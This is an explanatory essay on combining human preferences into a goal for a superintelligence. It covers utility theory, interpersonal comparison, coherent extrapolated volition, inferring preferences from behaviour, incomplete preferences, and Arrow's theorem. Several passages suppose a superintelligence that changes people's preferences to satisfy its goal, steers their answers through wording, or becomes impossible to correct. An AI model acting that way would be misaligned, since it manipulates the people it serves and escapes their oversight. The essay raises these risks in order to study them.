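# Combining human preferences into a goal for a superintelligence, and the problem of comparing utilities between people

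## What the task is and the concepts it needs

Preference aggregation is the problem of turning what many people want into a single ranking of options, or a single choice. The field that studies it, social choice theory, goes back to eighteenth-century work on voting and now includes economists, philosophers and computer scientists. Anyone who wants a superintelligence (an AI system that far outperforms people at almost every kind of thinking) to act on everyone's preferences faces the same problem, because they need a rule for turning those preferences into a goal for the system.

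Developers already do a version of this when they train current AI systems. People judge a model's behaviour, and the usual methods compress their judgements into one reward signal, which gives each answer a single score on everyone's behalf. Halpern (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, points out that this settles trade-offs between competing values implicitly and obscures how the conflicts were resolved. Those trade-offs matter much more with a superintelligence, and parts of the task have no close parallel in an election or a government budget.

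### What separates the task from an election or a budget

A superintelligence could choose among nearly all possible futures, a much wider range of options than a ballot or a government budget offers. A rule for combining preferences would therefore need people's preferences on matters nobody has asked them about. Such preferences can be hard to form. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a person can plausibly rank any two investment portfolios, but it is doubtful that she should be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty. The options also include who will exist. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a superintelligence that runs the world on humanity's behalf, and supposes that most humans would rather stay human than become technologically enhanced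 "posthumans". Whether posthumans come into existence could then depend on whether the designers counted the wishes of beings who do not exist yet.

Errors may also be permanent. Voters can replace a bad government, but a superintelligence with a badly specified goal may leave nobody able to correct it. This problem is worst when the error is in the rule for combining preferences, because that rule also governs any later attempt to change it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) used this point to argue against giving each person their own wish. People with separate wishes could not change the terms on which those wishes interact, so the programmers' mistakes about those terms would be "enshrined forever". He argued that a collective procedure can later hand over to individual ones, but not the reverse.

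The system would also have power over the preferences of the people it serves. Governments shape their citizens' preferences too, through schools for instance, but slowly, and citizens can object along the way. A superintelligence with the goal of satisfying preferences might find it easier to change them. Yudkowsky faced a related problem. His proposed system would predict what people will come to value, but its own output would be one of the major forces shaping that future, and he wrote that he was still working out how to keep the definition from being endlessly circular. The rule therefore has to specify whether the system serves the preferences people have before it acts or the ones they have afterwards.

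### Preferences, gambles and utility functions

A person prefers option A to option B if she considers A more desirable, or more worth choosing. An option can be an outcome that is certain or a gamble, also called a lottery, which assigns probabilities to outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a lottery with a 50 per cent chance of paying $100, a 20 per cent chance of $200 and a 30 per cent chance of $300. Gambles matter because even a very capable system will not be able to predict every consequence of its actions. Gambles are also the standard way to measure how strongly someone prefers one thing to another.

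A ranking alone doesn't contain enough information to compare gambles. Any set of numbers that rises with the ranking represents it equally well, so averages of such numbers mean nothing. Suppose one fifty-fifty gamble has prizes numbered 2 and 4, and another has prizes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Raising the top number from 5 to 10 leaves the ranking of the prizes unchanged, but the averages become 3 and 5, and the second gamble looks better.

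Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, got past this by asking people which gambles they prefer. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone likes a holiday in Cardiff best, Bangkok second and Amsterdam least. We give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. We then offer her either Bangkok for certain or a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until she does not mind which she gets. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4, because the gamble is worth 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0. This probability-weighted average is the gamble's expected utility.

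Numbers of this kind make up a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. They represent one person's preferences over outcomes and gambles, and they are not amounts of happiness. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a function exists for anyone whose preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: she can rank any two options, or count them as equally good.
- Transitivity: if she ranks A above B and B above C, she ranks A above C.
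- Continuity: if she ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she still prefers A when both options become parts of gambles that are otherwise identical.

A person who meets all four always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Real people meet them roughly at best.

The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends was arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, the same answer about the gamble puts Bangkok at 4, still three quarters of the way up, and each new number is four times the old one plus one. If u represents a person's preferences, then so does a·u + b, for any positive a and any b. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. We can convert between them because both measure the same temperature, but two people's preferences don't give us a way to convert one person's scale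 into the other's.

Suppose a second person in the holiday case has the same ranking and also names 3/4. The three holidays might range from terrible to wonderful for her, but only from quite bad to bad for the first person. Their choices would be identical, and so could their utility functions. An interpersonal comparison is a claim that relates one person's utility to another's. It can concern differences (is his gain bigger than her loss?) or levels (is he worse off than she is?), and both kinds need some fact or assumption beyond the utility functions.

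### Ana and Ben

Suppose that the whole population consists of two people, Ana and Ben, and that the system can carry out one of four plans.

| Plan | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 0.5 |
| X | 0.45 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 0.5 |
| Z | 0 | 0 |

Each scale runs from 0 for the person's worst plan to 1 for the best. Ana's 0.45 for X means she is indifferent between X for certain and a gamble with a 45 per cent chance of W and a 55 per cent chance of Z. Ben is indifferent between W and a coin toss between X and Z.

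An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns many people's preferences or utilities into one ranking or choice. Even tiny problems have a great many possible rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives a formula for counting the rules for a vote between two alternatives, where each rule is a table with one result for each combination of votes. If the result can be a tie, the formula gives 81 rules for two voters and 6,561 for three. Most of them are absurd, so theorists impose conditions to reduce the number.

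The least controversial condition is the Pareto condition, which requires the aggregate to prefer one option to another if everyone does. In the example, it places W above Z, and X above both Y and Z. A stronger form also ranks an option higher when somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other, which puts W above Y and Y above Z. Only W and X remain unranked, because Ana and Ben have opposite preferences between them.

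A linear rule settles such conflicts by comparing weighted sums of people's utilities. The exchange rate λ is the number of Ana's utility units that one of Ben's units counts for, so W scores 1 + 0.5λ and X scores 0.45 + λ. Ana loses 0.55 and Ben gains 0.5 in the move from W to X, so X scores higher only if 0.5λ is more than 0.55, which means that λ must exceed 1.1. At λ = 1, W leads by 1.5 to 1.45, but only because of how the utilities were scaled. Ben's same preferences could be recorded on a scale from 0 to 2, and a plain sum would then give 2 for W and 2.45 for X.

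A non-linear rule ranks options by something other than a weighted sum, such as a sum of square roots, a product or the lowest utility. Under such a rule, a larger λ can count against Ben instead of for him. Suppose 0 marks the same level for both people, and each plan is ranked by the utility of whoever does worse under it. At λ = 1.2 the sum puts X first, by 1.65 to 1.6, but the lowest-utility rule puts W first, because Ana's 0.45 under X is below Ben's 0.6 under W. At λ = 0.8 the sum puts W first and the lowest-utility rule puts X first. A larger λ gives Ben's gains more weight in a sum, but it also makes him count as better off and so less in need of help.

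This analysis would no longer hold if the system could change people's preferences. If it could make Ben like W as much as he likes X, W would have a utility of 1 for both him and Ana, and would have the highest sum at any positive λ. Ana would get her favourite plan, and Ben would not object because his preferences had been changed.

### Where the ideas come from

The modern theory begins with Kenneth Arrow's work in 1951. He asked which rules could turn individual rankings into a collective ranking, and proved that with three or more options, no rule meets five conditions that each seem plausible. He used only rankings because he held that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

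John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem starts from gambles instead. He assumed that each person maximises expected utility, that society does so too, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. From these assumptions he derived that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) notes that interpersonal comparisons enter through the weights. For Ana and Ben, the theorem supports using a weighted sum but does not determine λ.

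In 1970 Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's obstacle changes once a rule may use some interpersonal comparisons. He took Arrow's result as a sign that rankings give too little information to judge which state of society is better, even if they may be adequate for voting. Choosing a goal for a superintelligence seems closer to making that kind of judgement than to holding a vote.

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is the proposal that brought the problem to superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky published it in 2004 at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In his opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is for box B, even though he decided on A. CEV extends this idea to all of humankind. The system should act on "our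 wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more the people we would like to be, and had grown up further together. It should act "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere", and leave options open where humanity's course is still unpredictable. A separate difficulty is that this kind of extrapolation might not yield one answer.

Coherence, as Yudkowsky uses the term, increases as more people agree and as they hold their wishes more strongly, and decreases with opposition. A weak and confused preference of 60 per cent of humanity might therefore lose to a strong and clear one of 10 per cent. He also wanted the system to need less agreement to prevent something than to steer people into one particular future. Baum observes that weighing strength in this way means comparing it between individuals, so this version of CEV needs a λ just as any sum does. Later in his paper, Yudkowsky demoted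 these coherence rules to optional additions, arguing that requiring broad agreement could make it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better.

### The order of decisions

That demotion reflects a larger hope that the first version of the system need only be good enough to ask humanity what it wants instead, and could then rewrite or replace itself. If this worked, the specifier could leave most of the hard choices to the system. Baum argues that designers cannot "let the AI figure it out", because a procedure's answer to the question of who counts depends on whom it counted at the start. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Yudkowsky concedes much of this, writing that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision, and that different starting definitions might lead to different end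 points. Somebody still has to choose the first rule, though self-revision may limit the damage if that rule is poor.

Baum divides that choice into standing, measurement and aggregation. Standing concerns whose preferences to include. Yudkowsky would begin with the people alive today and let their collective volition decide whether to add chimpanzees later. Baum lists harder cases: children under 15 are about a quarter of living people, future generations could vastly outnumber the present one, and AI systems, if they count, can be copied until they outvote every biological population.

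The specifier must next measure each person's preferences and express them as definitely as the columns for Ana and Ben. The choice of method can determine the result. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people discount future gains and losses, in which the measured annual rates ran from −6 per cent, where later gains count for more than present ones, to infinity, where they count for nothing. Much of that spread appears to come from differences in procedure. The specifier also has to decide how to handle vague or contradictory preferences, and whether to use people's actual views or the ones they would reach on reflection.

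Aggregation involves at least two decisions, though Baum treats it as one. The specifier must decide whether, and on what basis, to compare utilities between people, and must also choose a rule for combining them. Neither decision strictly comes first. A linear rule needs λ, while a bargaining solution doesn't but needs a fallback, which is what each person would get without an agreement.

The specifier can test a candidate rule in three ways. The first is to check for majority tyranny, which means imposing a grave loss on a few people for smaller gains to many. The second is to check how the rule handles futures that contain different numbers of people. Under the standard definition, an aggregation rule applies to a fixed set of individuals, so a rule for Ana and Ben doesn't determine whether to bring a third person into being. The third is to run the rule on preferences collected from real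 people, which are less tidy than those in the Ana and Ben example. If the rule fails any of these tests, the specifier has to revise an earlier decision before the system starts to act.

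## When a person's own preferences are ill-defined

Ana's utility of 0.45 for plan X came from naming the exact gamble between W and Z that she found as good as X. Many people could not name one, or would name a different one next week, which leaves a weighted sum without a definite number for them. The cause matters because an undecided person needs a different remedy from someone the system has misread.

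### Four defects

A person may leave some pairs of options unranked. Suppose Ana cannot choose between X for certain and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of W and a 60 per cent chance of Z. We can test whether she is indifferent by raising the chance of W to 45 per cent. If she were indifferent before, she would now choose the improved gamble, so if she still cannot choose, her preferences are incomplete. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that a single utility function cannot represent incomplete preferences, which can arise when a person's values have no common measure.

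Choices can also contradict one another. Someone who picks A over B, B over C and C over A has no best option among the three, and no utility function fits her choices. The wording of a question can produce contradictions too. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told students about a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72 per cent took the certain option. Another group was given the same options described as deaths, either 400 for certain or a one-third chance of none and a two-thirds chance of 600, and only 22 per cent took the certain option. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently under the other wording. Muehlhauser and Helm cite this work in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) as evidence that people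 don't act as if they had consistent utility functions.

Preferences also change over time, sometimes within minutes. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, asked 21 people to judge whether a computer-controlled agent behaved respectfully in a simple apple-picking game. A language model then guessed at each person's criteria and suggested others. Seven people revised their idea of respect and judged the examples again. The study allowed only one return, so we don't know how many would have revised their view a second time. A change of mind is often an improvement, but the specifier still has to decide whether the earlier or the later view counts.

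The remaining defect is in the observer's evidence. Even if Ana's preferences were complete, consistent and stable, observers might be unable to infer them from her behaviour, because the same behaviour fits several combinations of preferences and mistakes.

### Why behaviour does not reveal what an imperfect agent wants

A man who leaves his umbrella on the train probably didn't want to get rid of it. We conclude this by assuming he wants to stay dry and is sometimes forgetful. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether an AI system could reach such conclusions from behaviour alone.

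Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as two hidden parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores every action in every situation from −1 to 1. The planner turns those scores into behaviour, and it includes all of the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. Together the two produce a policy, which specifies what the person does in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so watching the person for longer would not help. The observer must infer from the policy which reward function and planner produced it.

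Without further assumptions, a person's preferences can't be inferred from their behavior, because every reward function is compatible with every policy (the person's pattern of behavior). There is always some planner, meaning a way of turning preferences into actions, that produces the policy from the reward function, even if it's only one that ignores the reward function and outputs that policy regardless. Whatever a system does on the person's behalf, under some candidate reward function it will fall short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

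Scientists usually escape this kind of problem by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs them. Running a planner on a reward function takes only a little extra code, so no pair that yields the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a few extra lines are also enough to build absurd pairs out of the policy:

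- The person wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour whatever the rewards are.
- She wants, at every moment, exactly what she is doing, and she is perfectly rational.
- She hates everything she does and always picks the worst action available.

All three are about as simple as an explanation of her behaviour can be. A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to record how strong each bias is. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay for goods. A sensible explanation must specify the size of that effect for each person and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between cultures and within them, about which behaviour is irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer. This is less secure than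 their claim about the absurd pairs, which they prove for any programming language that can express a few basic operations in short code.

Another of their results does not depend on the conjecture. If both parts of the sensible explanation are reversed, the person wants the opposite of what we thought and systematically fails to get it. This reversed explanation fits the same behaviour, and its program is hardly any longer. For Ana, the reversal gives W a utility of 0, X 0.55, and both Y and Z 1. Ben's utilities stay the same. The sum was originally highest for W or X, depending on λ. After the reversal, it is highest for Y when λ is below 0.9 and for X when λ is above 0.9. It is never highest for W, the plan that Ana would choose for herself.

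The argument fails under some assumptions. Program length depends on the programming language, so a specifier could pick a language in which the right explanation is the shortest, but only if she already knew that explanation. A more common approach is to assume that people are noisily rational. In the standard version, the probability of a choice c is proportional to exp(β·E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is its expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The person chooses at random when β = 0 and approaches perfect choice as β grows. Since β cannot be negative, this assumption excludes the reversed Ana. It also treats mistakes as random, though many are systematic, so a system that relies on it will interpret a mistake Ana keeps repeating as something she wants.

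Muehlhauser and Helm suggest looking inside the brain instead. Neuroscientists distinguish a deliberate valuation system, which models the consequences of actions, from cruder systems that repeat whatever worked before. The deliberate system might hold a fairly consistent "hidden" utility function that the others often override. Brain data could considerably narrow the range of plausible planners. But treating one system's valuations as the person's real preferences, and the rest as interference, is a decision rather than a finding about the brain.

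Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's mistakes. Inferring preferences from behaviour may therefore be quite feasible in practice, but whoever specifies the goal has to supply the assumptions and cannot tell from any amount of behavioural data that they are wrong.

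### Representing a person by a set of utility functions

When preferences have gaps, we can describe a person with several utility functions at once. In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) proved that this works for anyone who meets the usual conditions on preferences over gambles apart from completeness. Such a person has a set U of utility functions, and she finds gamble p at least as good as gamble q exactly when

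Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in U.

Each sum is an expected utility, where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of outcome x under gambles p and q. If some functions in U give p the higher expected utility and others give q the higher, she does not rank the two gambles. If her preferences are complete, U needs only one function.

Suppose Ana's set contains a function for every value of X from 0.3 to 0.6, and every function assigns 1 to W and 0 to both Y and Z. She then prefers X to any gamble between W and Z with less than a 30 per cent chance of W, and prefers the gamble if that chance exceeds 60 per cent. Between 30 and 60 per cent, she has no preference. She prefers W to X because W has a higher value than X in every function.

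A set of utility functions handles gaps in a person's preferences well but other defects less well. Transitivity and independence must still hold, so no set can represent circular choices. A specifier could discard the comparisons that change with wording and count those pairs as unranked, but in the disease experiment that would leave no comparisons. The reversed preferences from the previous section are a bigger problem. If the set contains both a utility function and its negative, no option counts as preferred to any other, because whenever one function ranks an option higher, the other ranks it lower. The specifier must exclude such possibilities before the set is useful.

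Sets of this kind combine across people much as single functions do. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, extended Harsanyi's result about weighted sums to people with incomplete preferences. They give two reasons to allow for gaps: people may be undecided, or they may have complete preferences that an observer has only partly identified. In their theorem society too has a set of utility functions, and it must find p at least as good as q whenever everybody does. Under a technical condition, which holds for Ana and Ben, every function u₀ in society's set then has the form

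u₀ = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θₙuₙ + γ.

Here uᵢ is some function from person i's set, θᵢ is a nonnegative weight, and γ is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. Weighted sums are therefore still possible when people's preferences have gaps, but somebody must choose functions from each person's set and also the weights.

The choice of a person's weight can depend on the choice of her utility function. Danan and his co-authors construct a society that gives one person a weight of 1/4 when it uses one of her functions and 3/4 when it uses another, and that excludes the other two combinations. Their Pareto condition permits this. If a system treated Ana this way, her influence would depend on which account of her wishes it used. A specifier who wants to set her weight independently of that account needs a further principle.

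She also needs the full Pareto condition. If society only has to be indifferent between two gambles when everybody is, the same person can enter the sum twice, with a positive weight on one of that person's utility functions and a negative weight on another. Danan and his co-authors illustrate this with two people who are never both indifferent between any two different gambles, so the condition never constrains society.

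### How Ana's range reaches the group

If Ana's utility for X is a, then X scores a + λ and W still scores 1 + 0.5λ. X scores higher only if λ is greater than 2(1 − a).

| Ana's utility for X | X beats W if λ exceeds | Lead of W over X at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.45 | 1.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.1 |

When λ is below 0.8, W is the best plan for every function in Ana's set, and when λ is above 1.4, X is. Between those values, the best plan depends on which function is used. It is therefore undetermined at λ = 1, even though Ana is sure she prefers W to X and Ben is sure he prefers X to W. Ana's preferences are ill-defined only in how X compares with certain gambles, but the group's choice depends on that comparison. If λ is also uncertain, the undetermined region grows.

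Other defects produce the same kind of range. Ana might put X at 0.6 when an interviewer describes it by what she would keep, and at 0.3 when he describes it by what she would lose. Whoever words the question then determines which plan is chosen. She might also say 0.3 this year and 0.6 next year.

In a large population, the uncertainty in the total depends heavily on why the ranges exist. If they come from independent measurement errors, many of the errors cancel, and the uncertainty grows much more slowly than the population. If the ranges exist because people are undecided, there are no errors to cancel, and a million people with ranges 0.3 wide give a total that is uncertain by up to 300,000 units, because every selection of functions represents them equally well.

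### Whether better information would settle it

One proposed solution is to replace Ana's present preferences with those she would have if she were better informed. Philosophers call theories that define a person's good in this way full-information theories, and CEV applies a similar idea to everyone. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that extrapolated values could be simpler than current ones, and also more consistent, because people who notice a contradiction among their preferences sometimes revise them to remove it. They also suggest that people whose religious desires conflict might come to want more similar things if they learned that their beliefs were false. They leave open which procedure to use and whether it would lead to a unique set of final values.

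Somebody must also decide what "full information" means. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that preferences cannot settle this, so the decision brings in an outside judgement about what is good for people. In *Preferences*, an outline for a dissertation on full-information theories and superintelligence, Vallinder asks in what sense the fully informed preferences are still the ones the person held before. Vallinder also proposes to test whether a single aggregation procedure could work with every method of extrapolation, since the methods differ in how far they bring people into agreement. The outline does not report answers to either question.

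The order in which a person learns things also matters if learning changes what they care about. If new information changed only Ana's beliefs about where each plan leads, order would not matter for an ideal reasoner, because the same evidence supports the same conclusions in any order. But suppose it also changes what she cares about, and she spends a month among people who would suffer under X before meeting those who would flourish. She might settle at 0.3, while the reverse order might take her to 0.6, even though she would know the same facts. At λ = 1, she gets W in the first case and X in the second.

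That case is invented, but psychologists have documented milder ones. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of survey questions changed how people assessed their own values. They also describe an experiment in which researchers argued for one answer to a puzzle about rational choice, and some participants then contradicted their earlier judgement. These effects make it risky to assume that two long courses of reflection would reach the same conclusion, though effects seen in a short session don't establish how far apart the conclusions would be.

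Yudkowsky doesn't assume that a person's preferences are well-defined. He imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who would need years of education before he could specify an AI. Yudkowsky expects that Fred would produce different designs in different possible histories. He calls this unpredictability "spread". He uses "muddle" for self-contradiction and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. All three weaken the case for acting on a wish, though less so when the wish is to prevent something. He writes that if our remote future selves would probably attach a huge value to cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, that may not justify filling people's lives with it, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

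When spread and muddle grow too large, Yudkowsky's system leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way. This seems a sensible precaution, but it gives no single answer in the cases where Ana most needed one. If several ways of extrapolating her are defensible, each adds a utility function to her set, and her informed preferences could be less complete than her present ones. Yudkowsky allows for this, noting that extrapolating a person's wish to be better can increase her spread as well as reduce it.

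Actual reflection is less speculative because we can observe it. In Blair, Larson and Law's study of respectful behaviour, a language model given the reflective dialogue predicted participants' later judgements with 68 per cent balanced accuracy, which weights the "respectful" and "disrespectful" cases equally. A comparison method without the dialogue reached 59 per cent. In a smaller study of nine people judging dilemmas for self-driving cars, plain accuracy was 65 per cent with the dialogue and 53 per cent without.

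These gains are useful, but participants gave the test judgements after the dialogue. The results therefore show that reflection helped the system predict people's views after they had reflected, and the dialogue had helped to form those views. Several participants revised their definition of respect in response to the system's suggestions. No participant went through two different dialogues, so the study cannot show how much the suggestions determined each person's final views. An experiment that randomly assigned the suggestions and the order of topics would come much closer to an answer.

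### Replacing preferences with reasons

Edelman and colleagues think the problem comes from taking preferences as the input. A preference ranking records what a person chooses but not why. Someone who puts her career before her relationships has the same ranking whether she is ambitious or under social pressure. Rankings also don't distinguish a society's rejection of slavery from an arbitrary change of taste. Edelman and colleagues would replace rankings with "thick" models of value, which record how people justify their values, how the values depend on one another, and what would count as improving them.

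In one method they describe, a language model interviews people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply. Two people with opposite slogans about abortion may both want the reply to be kind and supportive, and a vote on the slogans would hide that agreement. The method could reduce conflict, but people who share a criterion can still rank W and X differently, and the specifier would then still need an exchange rate or some other rule.

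Reasons also help in judging how a person's values change over time. On one account that Edelman and colleagues discuss, a new value is an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in the old one, or if it explains when to favour each of two conflicting values. Respect for the listener, for example, might explain when honesty should give way to tact. But someone else might reconcile honesty and tact through loyalty to friends and make different choices. Both changes could count as improvements by this standard, which doesn't require the two people to end up with the same values, so the order of learning matters here as well. Edelman and colleagues say their approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

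Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and reject the goal of aligning one powerful system with the preferences of humanity. They want many AI systems, each following standards that suit its role, such as assistant, and that the people affected have negotiated. A specifier already committed to a single superintelligence can't adopt all of this plan, but she could still ask which standards people would accept for a system with that much power. The outcome of a negotiation depends on who drafts the first text and which issues come up early, so the result would depend on the order of a group's agenda instead of the order in which one person learns things.

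The richer accounts seem most useful for narrowing a set of utility functions. If Ana's 0.3 for X reflects pressure from her employer and her 0.6 reflects what she thinks makes a life go well, a system with this information has grounds to discard the 0.3. Preference-based methods need some knowledge of this kind anyway. Edelman and colleagues point out that the possible comparisons are endless, and choosing which ones to ask about requires some idea of what people value.

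### Acting on the range that is left

After all this, Ana may still have a range. The system could then leave the aggregate incomplete. At λ = 1, it would discard Y and Z and treat both W and X as permissible. It would need another reason to choose between them, such as a preference for the plan that is easier to reverse.

An agent with incomplete preferences can refuse any option that is worse than one it has already given up. This rule answers the familiar worry that such preferences will lead the agent in a circle and leave it worse off. Suppose a fifth plan resembles X but gives Ana 0.05 less. It scores between 1.25 and 1.55, while W scores 1.5, so it is unranked against W, as X is. Without the rule, a system that starts with X could swap to W and then to the fifth plan, which is worse than X for every function in Ana's set. The rule blocks the second swap. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise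 hold that agents can avoid exploitation without the global coherence that expected utility theory requires.

The system could instead average over the set. Equal weight on all values from 0.3 to 0.6 gives 0.45 and makes W the best plan at λ = 1. This is reasonable if the range reflects errors in measuring a definite preference. If Ana is undecided, averaging assigns her a precise view that she doesn't hold. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. For example, suppose the system averages only the two end functions and rescales the second to run from 0 to 3, so that W is 3 and X is 1.8. The averages are then 2 for W and 1.05 for X, which puts X at 0.525 on the original scale and makes X the best plan. The functions within Ana's set have no natural common unit, so combining them raises the same problem as comparing utilities between people.

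The system could also ask Ana. Yudkowsky thinks that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a human friend should accept his answer and stop extrapolating. But a superintelligence cannot ask everyone about everything, and it could probably steer the answer by its choice of words. Ana also has a reason to distort her answer, because W is her favourite plan whatever X is worth to her, and at λ = 1 any figure below 0.5 ensures that W is chosen. Her answer would be more trustworthy if she didn't know which plans depended on it, but then she would also know less about what she was deciding.

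## What can be decided from rankings alone

A specifier who distrusts figures like Ana's 0.45 and sees no defensible way to set λ could ask people only to rank the plans, and refuse to compare one person's utilities with another's. This settles little for Ana and Ben, who agree that W is better than Z but tie in a vote between W and X. Adding more voters usually breaks a tie, so majority voting is the obvious rule to try.

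### A cycle among three voters

Suppose Cara joins them. Ben was indifferent between W and Y, and he now slightly prefers Y. Leaving Z aside, the three people have these rankings:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | W | X | Y |
| Ben | X | Y | W |
| Cara | Y | W | X |

Ana and Cara prefer W to X, Ana and Ben prefer X to Y, and Ben and Cara prefer Y to W. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each person's ranking is transitive. Whichever plan the system carries out, two of the three people would have preferred the same alternative. Nicolas de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

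Voting in rounds produces a winner but doesn't remove the cycle. If the system compares W with X and then compares the winner with Y, Y wins. Starting with X and Y leads to W, and starting with Y and W leads to X. The plan left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever chooses the order of the votes decides the outcome.

How often cycles occur depends on how people's rankings relate to one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cycles would be probable in large electorates if every combination of rankings were equally likely, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that cycles cannot occur if the options lie on a line, as tax rates do, and each person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite then beats every alternative.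 Deliberative polls provide some evidence that discussion moves people towards rankings that fit a shared line of this kind. But the futures open to a superintelligence differ in so many respects that they seem unlikely to fit on one line.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect replacement for majority voting. These are the five conditions that no rule can meet together when there are three or more options:

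- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Ordering: the collective ranking is complete and transitive.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers A to B, A comes above B.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

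Majority voting fails only the ordering condition. The Borda count, in which each voter gives four points to her favourite of four options, three to the next and so on, always yields an ordering but fails independence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with 15 voters, option z beats option x by 52 points to 51. One voter then moves x from second place to first and z from third place to last. She still prefers x to z, as she did before, and no other voter changes her ranking, but x now beats z by 52 to 51.

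The proof of the theorem uses decisive groups. A group is decisive if, whenever all its members prefer one option to another, that option ranks higher in the combined ranking, whatever everyone else prefers. The Pareto condition makes the whole population decisive. The proof then shows that smaller and smaller groups are decisive, until only one person is left.

The proof first shows that a group able to decide one pair of options can decide every pair. Suppose the collective ranking puts W above X whenever all the group's members prefer W and everyone else prefers X. Take a case in which the members rank W above X and X above Y, while the outsiders rank X above both W and Y. The collective ranking puts W above X by assumption and X above Y because everyone agrees on that, so by transitivity it puts W above Y. The outsiders may rank W and Y either way. By independence, the collective ranking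 of W and Y depends only on how individuals rank those two, so W comes above Y whenever all the members prefer it. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs.

Suppose Ana and Ben are jointly decisive and the three people have the rankings in the table. Ana and Ben both prefer X to Y, so X comes above Y. If W also comes above Y, Ana has prevailed on that pair against Ben and Cara. Power over one pair extends to every pair, so she is decisive alone. If W does not come above Y, it must come below X. Ben has then prevailed against Ana and Cara, who both prefer W to X, so he is decisive alone. Either way, one of them is a dictator. The same argument shows that any larger decisive group contains a smaller one, so applying it repeatedly, starting with the whole population, leads to a single dictator.

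The missing information matters when one case becomes a rule for all cases. Ana might deserve to get W over Y in the table's situation because Y would ruin her, while Ben and Cara barely care. In another situation, she might barely care and Y might save their lives. The rankings are the same in both situations, and independence rules out using a third option to tell them apart. So if Ana prevails against everyone else in one case, she must prevail in every case.

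### Giving up a condition

A specifier could drop the requirement of a complete ordering and rank one plan above another only when everyone agrees. The resulting ranking is transitive, but with billions of people it leaves nearly every pair of plans unranked. If she counted those pairs as ties, the ties would not be transitive. Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that a rule which gives up transitivity only for ties, and keeps the other conditions, creates an oligarchy, which is a group that gets its way whenever its members agree and in which each member has a veto. If the group is all of humanity, any one person can stop the system from ranking a plan above another that she prefers to it.

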